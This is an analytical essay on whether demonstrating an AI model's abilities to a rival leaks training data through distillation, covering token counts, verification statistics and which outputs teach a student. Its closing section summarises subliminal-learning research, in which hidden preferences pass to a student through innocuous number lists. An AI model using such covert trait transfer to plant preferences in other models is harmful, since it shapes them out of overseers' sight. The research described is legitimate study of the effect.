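# Distillation of demonstrated AI capabilities by rivals with access to model outputs

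## What a demonstration hands over

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models because a small student costs less to run than its teacher. Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* gives the example of Google, which makes its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. (Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on emerging technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.) But anyone who can question a model and keep its answers can collect training data for distillation, including competitors and foreign governments. This is a problem for a developer or state that wants to convince a rival that its model is strong. The most direct proof is to let the rival try the model, but the rival can then train on its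 outputs.

In June and early July 2025, two direct competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested each other's models. Anthropic ran its in-house tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its own on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API that any paying developer can use, and each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other's tests would run. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An automated tester built on Claude invented situations and played the user in conversations with the OpenAI models. The misuse scores average about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. If that is the count for each model, and the two sides took equal turns, Anthropic collected some 26,000 replies from every model it tested.

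In its half of the exercise, OpenAI received Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, as well as the answers themselves. OpenAI (2025) published excerpts that include this reasoning. In one, Opus 4 works out how to turn down a request for a poem that would spell out a secret password. Anthropic had to leave out any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. The exercise was about safety, and neither company was trying to prove how strong its model was. But a developer that did want to prove it would end up in much the same position, with a competitor holding its model's answers.

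Companies already disagreed that summer about what a competitor may do with those answers. On 1 August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the run-up to GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that an OpenAI spokesperson defended this as industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing a WIRED story, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it systematically with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-sensitive prompts. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with its models, but the company said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This distinction is hard to enforce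 because the prompts and answers from a benchmark run can serve unchanged as a training set, and the provider does not see what happens to them later.

### How a model learns

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Toner told the senators that the weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, and that companies treat that file as the thing they most need to protect. Outsiders usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the company's servers, where the weights remain, and gets text back.

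CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper that argues for a tougher American response to Chinese distillation, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, including much of the public internet. This gives it broad knowledge but little polish. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce high-quality example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems itself, sometimes with web search or a coding environment, and receives a reward when it succeeds, which reinforces the strategies that worked. A program can check the result when there is a definite right answer. For messier work, such as translating a whole codebase into another programming language, developers may need a capable model as the judge.

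A rival's transcripts fit into supervised fine-tuning most easily, since that stage runs on example answers and does not care who wrote them.

### Two senses of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used "distillation" more narrowly than people do now. Their models were classifiers, which assign a probability to every class, including the wrong ones. They observed that a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. The probabilities of the wrong classes therefore carry information that the label "BMW" alone does not. They trained the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which they called soft targets, after first making the list more even so that the very small probabilities would affect the training.

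The method worked well on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network that learned from the labels alone made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still read most of the threes in the test correctly, misreading 133 of 1,010. Most of those mistakes came from one badly set number that made the student too unlikely to answer "3". Once the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, though they chose the new value to do best on the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The teacher had passed on a good deal about threes through its probabilities for pictures of other digits.

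Hinton and colleagues also wrote that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could move into a network of another shape. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a student that sees enough of the mapping can acquire the knowledge without ever seeing the teacher's weights, which matters for anyone who relies on keeping weights secret.

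For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, so distillation in the 2015 sense would require the full list of probabilities at every step of every answer. An API customer mostly gets only the chosen token at each step. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI concludes that the technical form is not possible through an API at all, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation, which is training a model to predict a stronger model's text. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives a similar explanation, but adds that a student can still learn quite a bit from a closed model by putting questions to it and training on the answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large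 AI companies founded, also distinguishes between a company distilling its own model, which can use the teacher's probabilities and inner activations, and an outsider, who often has only the outputs.

From here on, distillation has the everyday meaning, training on a stronger model's outputs, unless the 2015 method is under discussion by name.

### Arrow's paradox, and where a model differs

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a version of this problem in markets for information. The buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a US agent who wants to sell Moscow a list of American agents' names. The KGB will not pay before checking the names, and has no reason to pay once it knows them. Arrow noted that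 the problem disappears if the seller keeps property rights in the use of the information. He doubted that the law could fully secure those rights, because using information productively reveals some of it, and because nobody can draw a sharp line between one item of information and a similar one. Without full protection, buyers rely on cruder signs, such as the past value of similar information.

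One look at the list of names gives away everything of value, but a demonstration of a model discloses only samples of its behaviour, not the valuable weights. Toner insists that nobody can steal a model wholesale by distillation, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. The spy could also offer a sample. He could give the KGB three names out of a hundred to check, which would establish the value of the other ninety-seven while keeping them secret. Arrow's paradox would mostly disappear if a model's answers were like these names, with a sample revealing nothing about the rest.

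The KGB can't work out a fourth name from three, but a student trained on a teacher's answers to some questions may also get better at questions nobody asked the teacher. The missing threes are the clearest example. That student had the teacher's full probabilities, which a tester with an API does not get, so the experiment proves only that such a leak is possible. Most of the dispute over demonstrations is about how far this happens with plain text, which is an empirical question. Arrow's buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, but a student has to train, which favours the teacher's developer. The Frontier Model Forum, which has an interest in stressing the danger, concedes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer can obtain and how much computing power it has.

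*NDAI Agreements* (2025) illustrates Arrow's paradox with John Harrison, who had to reveal his marine chronometer to the people he hoped would pay for it. As one remedy, it proposes a sealed computing environment in which AI agents for the buyer and seller examine an invention and bargain over it, with everything deleted if they reach no agreement. A rival who tests a model over an API works on its own computers, so it can keep the outputs.

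### The argument in four steps

The fear that a demonstration gives the demonstrated ability away depends on four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. A rival is convinced of a model's strength only by seeing it work on tasks that the rival chose.
2. What the rival sees is training signal, meaning material that would improve a student trained on it.
3. Training on it does improve the rival's model.
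4. The gain is large compared with what the rival could have reached alone.

The support for (1) comes from the theory of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models a state that can announce, without risk or sacrifice, how willing it is to fight. The announcement changes nothing, because a state that would back down has every reason to make the same announcement as one that would fight, and the listener knows it. A signal is informative only if sending it involves a risk or sacrifice that a weaker state would not accept. AI strength is especially hard for outsiders to observe. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and points out that satellites can give a fair idea of a country's data centres but not of what the models inside them can do. An open test is an informative signal, since a developer with a weak model would not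 volunteer for one. A test on tasks the developer chose is less informative, since the model may have rehearsed them.

Fearon also explains why the strong may prefer to keep quiet, using the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as his example. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and saw no need for concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff, with far better intelligence and a better idea of his own army, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not have fully explained why it might win without partly revealing how. A leaky demonstration has the same defect. It also makes a poor signal, because a weak model has little to teach, so the leak does the most harm to a developer who is telling the truth. But because (1) says "only", it is false as it stands if a rival would accept a score from a tester it trusts or a finished proof that it can check for itself.

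Claim (2) seems nearly obvious for open testing. One method the Frontier Model Forum lists is to put selected prompts to a strong model, collect the responses, and fine-tune another model on the pairs. A test transcript is a set of such pairs. The freedom to choose tasks makes the test convincing, but it also lets the tester ask about exactly the skills its own model lacks, a point CNAS makes about distillation generally. The 2025 conversations about sycophancy and misuse would not teach a student model much mathematics, whereas a test of strength consists of hard problems with, if the tested model is good enough, correct solutions. The tester also reveals information. sn scratchpad's *The Reverse Information Paradox* is about customers who have to reveal what they know to get good work out of a model, and a rival that brings its best private test questions to someone else's API has to do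 the same.

The evidence on (3) is more uneven. Lambert, who builds models, writes in the Interconnects post that a lab without its own training pipeline for some skill can make massive gains from a little of the leading model's data. He also writes that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He thinks distillation gets harder as reinforcement learning takes over more of training, because the student has to generate its own attempts and another model's text cannot replace them. CNAS offers a partial answer: the stronger model can still grade the student's attempts. This works only while the student's developer has access, so it is more of a worry with a standing API account than with a test that ends.

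Nobody outside the companies concerned has measured (4) directly for a leading model. CNAS notes that a clean experiment would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. It instead infers a benefit from the firms' conduct, arguing that capable firms in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not help. That may be so, but their conduct shows only that they think the data is worth its price, and API access costs little compared with chips. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Lambert finds Anthropic's concern fair but would not call distillation crucial. All three are discussing distillation campaigns, the organised collection of outputs against a provider's terms. The campaigns Anthropic reported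 against Claude involved more than 16 million exchanges by its own count. A demonstration on the scale of the 2025 exercise would give a rival only a few tens of thousands of replies to train on.

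## How many answers prove a skill and how many teach it

A rival that only wants to know whether a model can do a certain kind of work may need far fewer replies than the 2025 exercise produced. A reply can be evidence, if it changes what the rival believes about the model, and training signal, if it would improve the rival's own model. A few good results can change the rival's beliefs a lot, while training usually takes thousands of examples or more. If that gap is wide enough, a developer could prove a skill while giving away almost no training signal.

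### Twenty tasks

Suppose the rival writes 20 new tasks of one kind, for example finding the bug in a program, and both sides agree that 13 correct solutions make a pass. If a model solves a proportion p of such tasks, and success on one does not affect the next, its chance of passing is the sum, for k from 13 to 20, of

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tasks it gets right. A model that solves 30% of such tasks passes about 0.1% of the time, and one that solves 80% passes about 97% of the time.

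A pass is therefore roughly 750 times as likely from the strong model as from the weak one. If the rival thought before the test that there was a one in ten chance it was testing the strong model, a pass should make it about 99% sure. If it thought the chance was one in a hundred, it should end up about 88% sure. The rival could even stop early if the first seven answers were all correct, because each correct answer is 8/3 times as likely from the strong model, and seven in a row give a ratio above 900.

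The test can be this short because 30% and 80% are far apart. A model that solves half of such tasks passes 13% of the time, and one that solves 60% passes 42% of the time, so a rival that sees a pass can't be sure whether the model solves 60% of tasks or 80%. Telling 60% from 80% as reliably takes about 120 tasks, and telling 70% from 80% takes about 450, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. A developer far ahead of its rival can prove its lead with few answers, but one that claims a narrow lead has to show many more.

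### The same answers as training data

If each task takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the rival has seen 400,000 tokens by the end of the 20-task test, about as much text as three novels. Public training sets are much larger. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that Stanford Alpaca, an early set for teaching models to chat, has about 10 million tokens, and that OpenThoughts 3, a large set of reasoning traces, has about 10 billion. The table compares the test with these and other collections.

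| Collection | Tokens | Multiple of the 20-task test |
|---|---|---|
| The 20-task test | 400,000 | 1 |
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | about 10 million | 25 |
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning set (2024) | about 500 million | 1,250 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation data (2025) | 4.3 billion | about 11,000 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | about 10 billion | 25,000 |
| Olmo 3 reasoning set (2025) | about 20 billion | 50,000 |
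| Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported (2026) | 150 to 400 billion, by Lambert's estimate | 375,000 to 1 million |

The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on about 800,000 example answers, most of them worked solutions from an earlier version of the model. It also used this set to distil R1 into smaller models. The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, based on the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also uses about 4 billion. The higher figure of 6.4 billion, which CNAS repeats, is an early estimate from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which assumed 8,000 tokens an example. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times in training, so the student models processed more tokens than either figure.

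The Olmo 3 figure comes from the Interconnects post by Lambert, who worked on the model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on a later model from the same family, gives 45.4 billion tokens for Olmo 3's reasoning fine-tuning. That total probably counts two passes over the data, at about 23 billion tokens each, which is consistent with Lambert's figure. The sets in the table also overlap, since *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 940,000 examples that use questions from OpenThoughts 3.

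The last row is the least certain because Anthropic published numbers of exchanges, which Lambert converted to tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At R1's average of 5,355 tokens, the 16 million or so exchanges would come to about 88 billion tokens, still 20 times R1's set. CNAS claims that the total, even split evenly among the three accused companies, would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures, an even split would give each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. The split was also far from even, since Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek.

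Lambert calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", and those 150,000 exchanges show why. At his rate they contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as much as R1's whole set, yet he expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI concluded from the R1 data that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model, fresh from pre-training, into a competent reasoner. Both can be right if a base model has far more to gain than the latest model of a lab with its own training pipeline. The kind of output matters too, since DeepSeek apparently used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers.

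The figure of 20,000 tokens per task is also an assumption, and it may be too high or too low. The maths examples in R1's set average about 6,100 tokens, and at that length the 20 tasks would yield only 122,000. But the tasks that would impress a rival most may be much longer. CNAS mentions training problems that take 10 million tokens to solve. Twenty of those would produce 200 million tokens, 20 times the size of Alpaca. Much of such a transcript would presumably be files and program output rather than the model's own writing, so it would be less useful as training data than the same number of tokens written by the model. Still, a developer that demonstrates long projects can't rely on the small numbers in the table's first row.

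The most systematic evidence on students trained with few examples comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025). *OpenThoughts* fine-tuned a small open model on sets of 316 to 31,600 worked answers, and the model's scores rose strongly with the size of the set. Even the smallest set is well above the 20-task test. At the average length of the project's final OpenThoughts 3 examples, it would hold about 2.6 million tokens, more than six times what the rival saw. The experiments did not go as low as 20 examples, but nothing in them suggests that performance jumps there.

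One reason to distrust tokens as a measure altogether is that the student sometimes already has the skill as a latent capability, which it shows only when someone prompts it well or trains it lightly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information it takes to bring out such a skill. It defined the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights and reaches a chosen score, counting any training examples or added weights the program carries. The paper tested school maths, translation and following instructions, and for some of these tasks a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, was enough for strong performance.

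The transcripts of the 20-task test are bigger than that. At about four characters a token, they come to 1.6 megabytes, or 13 million bits before compression. In principle, that is enough room for everything a student with the latent skill would need. A rival wouldn't necessarily get it from them, though, because the researchers searched for short programs with plenty of training data at hand and counted only the length of the final program. They also found that models straight from pre-training usually needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes before their scores levelled off, while models that had been through later training needed far less.

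Evidence can also be measured in bits, with each bit doubling the odds, so a ratio of 750 is between nine and ten bits. A bare list of which tasks the model passed holds at most 20 bits. The rival got nearly all of the transcripts' 13 million bits only because it saw the full answers.

### Fifty skills

Twenty tasks prove one skill, but a state deciding whether to back down in a crisis, or a company deciding whether to merge, will ask about many. Proving 50 skills at 20 tasks each takes 1,000 tasks and 20 million tokens, twice as many tokens as the Alpaca dataset.

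A thousand examples is also about the size of the smallest training sets that have worked. Guha and colleagues mention two, s1 and LIMO, whose makers chose the examples by hand for quality and difficulty, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 examples made a raw model good at following instructions. A rival's test resembles these sets because the rival carefully picks hard tasks and the strong model answers them, but its 1,000 tasks cover 50 skills with 20 examples each, while s1 and LIMO concentrate on reasoning. If the student learns each skill separately, it has only 20 examples of each, but if it learns something general, such as checking its work, all 1,000 examples help.

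The developer may not need 1,000 tasks, though, if it claims only that the model is strong in general, not that it has every skill on the list. To estimate the average success rate over all 50 skills, the rival can draw tasks at random from the whole list. It needs about as many as it would for a single skill, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. Twenty tasks from the mixed list would distinguish a model that solves 30% of them from one that solves 80%, but they would not reveal that the stronger model is hopeless at chemistry, for example. A rival worried about one particular weapon or market would want to test that skill by itself, which would again take 20 tasks.

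Even an honest developer that insists on proving all 50 skills will probably fail at least one test by bad luck. A model that solves 80% of tasks in every skill has a 97% chance of passing each test, but only about a 20% chance of passing all 50. To make passing all of them likely, each test would need thirty-odd tasks, for a total above 1,500. Or the two sides could agree in advance to allow a couple of failures, which would not require disclosing any more answers.

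### Why a suspicious rival asks for more

All of this assumes that the rival worries only about luck. A rival that suspects cheating has other reasons, some of them good, to ask for more answers.

The model may have memorised the answers, even if its developer tried to prevent this. When preparing R1, DeepSeek searched its pre-training data for passages that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions or their answers, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 may still be inflated. Writing new tasks mostly solves the problem. But a rival can't easily tell whether a new task resembles something on the internet, so it may also test variants of each task, with different numbers or names, to check whether the model still answers correctly.

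Hidden selection is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer's model has a 30% chance of solving each task, but the developer secretly runs it five times on each and submits the best attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If the developer can recognise a successful attempt, as it often can with code by running the program, this weak model will pass the test as reliably as the 80% model. Some gains from repeated attempts need no human judge. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, scored 77.9% on a 2024 American school mathematics competition with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% when the researchers took the majority answer from several attempts. Such a gain is arguably real ability that takes more computation, but a rival wants to know how much computation each answer took.

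The natural check is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answer is right, which researchers already do when they have no reason to suspect anybody. DeepSeek tested R1 by running each problem of that competition 64 times and each question of a 500-question mathematics test 16 times. The second test alone produced 8,000 answers. If those answers were as long as the maths examples in R1's training set, they would total about 49 million tokens, almost five times as many as in Alpaca. A rival that followed normal evaluation practice would therefore collect far more than 20 answers without any bad intent.

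Repeated answers to the same questions are also decent training data. Guha and colleagues found that 16 answers to each of a smaller number of questions taught a student model about as well as single answers to many questions. They also tried several ways of removing wrong answers from the training set, and none significantly improved the results. A rival could therefore train on all the repeated answers, including the wrong ones.

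People could also be helping. A team of experts could work out the solutions and type them in, and 20 tasks is not many for a team. Asking for more answers would rule this out, since no team could answer 1,000 hard questions in an hour, but a tight deadline works nearly as well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek was serving R1 at about 50 tokens a second in January 2025. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer takes under seven minutes, and no person can write 15,000 words of correct working in that time. If the rival sends all 20 tasks at once with a tight deadline, people can contribute little. The deadline also limits hidden attempts, though a developer with enough chips can run those in parallel.

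Finally, the rival cannot see which model is answering. A developer might pass off a bigger, costlier model as the one it sells, or forward the questions to another company's model. Some outside analysts try to tell models apart by the words they overuse. Epoch AI describes a family tree of models built this way, but isn't sure how much weight to give it. Such methods work better with more text, so the rival has another reason to keep asking questions. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran could replace these methods.

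It seems to me a mistake to treat these worries as one general argument for volume.

After the first few dozen tasks on a skill, a rival learns less and less from each further answer about whether the model has that skill, but every answer still adds to the data the rival could train on. Asking for ten times as many answers of the same sort mainly rules out luck, which was already a small worry after 20 tasks. Fresh questions are a better check for memorised answers, and a deadline is a better check for human help.

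A rival that mainly wants training data can also give the same reasons. It can easily fake doubts about memorisation, and it can afford many answers. A thousand tasks of 20,000 output tokens each would have cost $1,200 at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1 in January 2025. The developer therefore can't infer much about the motive from the size of a request. It may learn more from the content, since a rival that only wants proof should be willing to accept tasks from skills it already has.

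### Measuring the leak

No published study appears to have measured how much a rival's model gained from a real verification exercise. The nearest evidence comes from training experiments like those of Guha and colleagues, who tried to build the best training set they could. CNAS's list of the evidence it wants on distillation includes more controlled experiments and a better map of the companies that resell access to American models, but nothing on what a rival's model could gain from a verification exercise.

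Such a study would be much cheaper than the with-and-without training experiment, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and which CNAS considers out of reach. Researchers could take two open models, let the stronger one answer 20, 100 and 1,000 tasks, fine-tune the weaker one on the transcripts, and test it on new tasks of the same kind. For comparison, they would also need to train a copy of the weaker model on its own correct attempts at the same tasks, because practice alone might account for some of the gain. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on a small model, most of them with 31,600 examples each, so academic researchers could easily do the computing. CNAS warns that results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones. It would also help to run the experiment on two weaker models, one already trained on the skill with reinforcement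 learning and one not, since the R1 data and Lambert's view of the DeepSeek exchanges suggest they would gain very different amounts.

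## Which kinds of output teach a student

An experiment like that would also have to record what kind of output the weaker model trained on, because a thousand tokens of one kind can teach far more than a thousand of another. A rival might see the stronger model's final answers, its reasoning traces or a record of the tools it used. The rival might also get tasks the model wrote, the model's grades for the rival's own answers or, rarely, the model's token probabilities. All of these can train a student, but in different ways and at different stages.

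### Copying probabilities and copying text

Full token probabilities are the richest output. A model gives every possible next token v a raw score z(v), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues put a number τ, called the temperature, into that formula:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

The sum runs over every token u that the model knows. At τ = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher τ evens them out. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 6, 3 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and at τ = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training lowers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists:

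L_KL = τ² × Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S is the student's. The logarithm measures how far the student's probability is from the teacher's, and multiplying it by p_T makes errors on the teacher's likely tokens count the most. The loss is zero only when the two lists of probabilities match. A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments that training makes to the student's weights, and the factor τ² restores their size.

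A rival that has only the teacher's text uses the negative log-likelihood, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, write it as an average over the N tokens of an answer y to a prompt x:

L_NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p_S(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

For each token the teacher wrote, the formula adds a larger number to the sum the less likely the student was to write that token at that point. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

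The two losses are closely related. If the teacher chose the next token many times at the same point in an answer, the average negative log-likelihood of those choices would approach the KL divergence at τ = 1 plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Text therefore trains the student towards the same target as probabilities do, but the student needs more tokens because each one is a single sample from the teacher's distribution.

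Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small teacher models to favour a particular animal, then compared students that matched a teacher's probabilities with students that copied its text. The students that matched probabilities picked up the preference in fewer training steps. A few hundred distinct samples, reused many times, passed on about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did. The preference passed most strongly when students used only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position, out of about 50,000. An API that returned even the ten most likely tokens with their probabilities would probably leak much more than one that returned only text. A developer can leave the probabilities out of a demonstration, because nobody needs them to check whether a bug is fixed.

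### What the other outputs train

CNAS describes four ways Chinese developers allegedly use the outputs of American models. In synthetic data generation, the American model writes new scenarios, tasks and answers. In chain-of-thought extraction, it outputs its reasoning traces. In data cleaning, it identifies duplicates, errors and junk in the other developer's training set. In reward modelling, it grades the other model's attempts. According to CNAS, the first three feed into pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, while reward modelling feeds into reinforcement learning. CNAS also argues that the stages compound, since a model that has learned from good examples solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from.

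The table matches these uses to the outputs a rival might see.

| Output | How it trains a student | Stage | CNAS's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full token probabilities | Student matches them (KL loss) | Any | Not on its list |
| Final answers | Student copies long ones; short ones serve as an answer key | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Synthetic data |
| Reasoning traces | Student copies each step | Pre-training, fine-tuning | Chain-of-thought extraction |
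| Records of tool use | Student copies the model's own actions | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data |
| Newly written tasks | Student practises on them | All three | Synthetic data |
| Verdicts on the rival's data | Developer drops bad examples | Pre-training, fine-tuning | Data cleaning |
| Grades for the student's answers | Student repeats what scored well | Reinforcement learning | Reward modelling |

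A bare final answer, such as a number, is only a few tokens long, so a student model learns little by copying it. But a hard question paired with its correct answer can be used for reinforcement learning, because the developer can check the student's own attempts against the answer. Answers from a capability demonstration add less, because a rival that can score the demonstration usually knows them already. The exception is work that is easier to check than to do. For example, a rival may have a program that tests whether a bug is fixed but no working fix, so a fix from the model gives it something new.

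A reasoning trace gives the student thousands of tokens to copy in addition to the final answer, including failed approaches that the teacher abandoned. CNAS notes that many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason.

In a record of tool use, the teacher's actions alternate with the tools' responses. The rival can compute the loss on the actions alone and treat the rest as context. The student then learns when to look something up, which command to try and what to do when a command fails. If the rival built the test environment, as it would for a convincing test, it can also let its own model practise there. It could do that without the teacher, though the teacher's successes show which tasks are solvable and how.

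Asking a model to write new tasks can bring out material that its developer considers secret. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote questions and answers very close to those they had trained on. The researchers collected about 930,000 of these, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and fine-tuned a base model on the result. On most of eight benchmarks, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned on the original data, though it scored only 50% against 66% on one that tests following instructions. In a second experiment, reinforcement learning on 57,000 extracted questions and answers recovered most of a 7-billion-parameter model's gains in mathematics.

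Barbero and colleagues tested their method only on open models, and it requires control over formatting markers that users of closed APIs can't set. Someone might still get similar material from a closed model by asking it for many exam questions. Writing questions is weak evidence of being able to solve them, so a developer can refuse such requests in a capability test without weakening its case much.

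### Why a grade can train a model

A grade looks harmless because it gives a rival no method to copy. For example, the model might reply only "wrong" when the rival submits a solution.

Reinforcement learning needs no text to copy, however. The student writes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, y_1 to y_16, and each gets a reward r_i. In the simplest version, training then moves the weights in the direction

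Σ (r_i − r̄) × ∇ log p_S(y_i | x)

where r̄ is the average reward and ∇ log p_S(y_i | x) is the change in the weights that would make attempt i more likely. Attempts that scored above average become more likely and the others less so. The teacher's text has dropped out entirely, and all that the teacher supplies is r_i. Suppose the student solves the problem once in 16 tries. It already has a correct solution somewhere in its own output, thousands of tokens long, and the grade tells its developer which one it is.

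A teacher's grades are therefore worth most on work that no program can check, such as a translated codebase.

Grades can also be much finer than pass or fail. Tang and colleagues describe a method from the company Thinking Machines Lab in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. Averaged over the student's writing, this reward is the negative of the KL divergence at τ = 1 with teacher and student swapped, so raising it brings the two models' probabilities closer together. A grade and a list of probabilities are thus the same sort of training signal, except that the grade is given once per answer and the probabilities once per token.

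A developer that tries to prove its model has good judgement risks giving a rival training data. The natural test is to ask the model which solutions in a set are wrong, and the rival could fill that set with attempts from a model it is training. Twenty grades would be too few to train on, but a rival that saved many thousands could train its own grader to use after losing access. The developer can reasonably defend against this by grading only solutions that the rival already knows to be right or wrong, and by insisting that the rival lodge its answer key with a third party beforehand. Grades that only confirm the key add nothing to the rival's training.

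### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn things from a teacher's outputs that no reader would find in them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They threw out malformed lists, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model on them. A control student trained on lists from a model with no such instruction. When the researchers asked both for their favourite animal, the first student tended to name the teacher's.

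Preferences for people also transferred, most strongly for politicians. A student built on Qwen, a Chinese open model, named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's lists from the control lists. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral, and in Qwen the preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers fell instead of rising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight further kinds of task with Qwen and found that animal preferences transferred in all of them.

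The original explanation assumes that teacher and student begin with the same weights. A taste for owls is then a small shift in the teacher's weights, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher on any subject shifts in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that changes the model's behaviour when added. Instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and training a student on the numbers the teacher then generates installs a similar vector in the student. These vectors do not match across models. Adding a trait's vector to OLMo made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

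Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether teacher and student must share starting weights, and found that this is not strictly necessary. When the student trained on number lists and came from the same model as the teacher, 97% of training runs ended with a stronger preference than any control run. In those runs, the student chose the animal's name a median of 35 percentage points more often than its control. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, only 19% of runs beat every control, by a median of 0.8 points. When students trained on probabilities instead of text, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. These were mostly very small models, and the strongest results between different models came after so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

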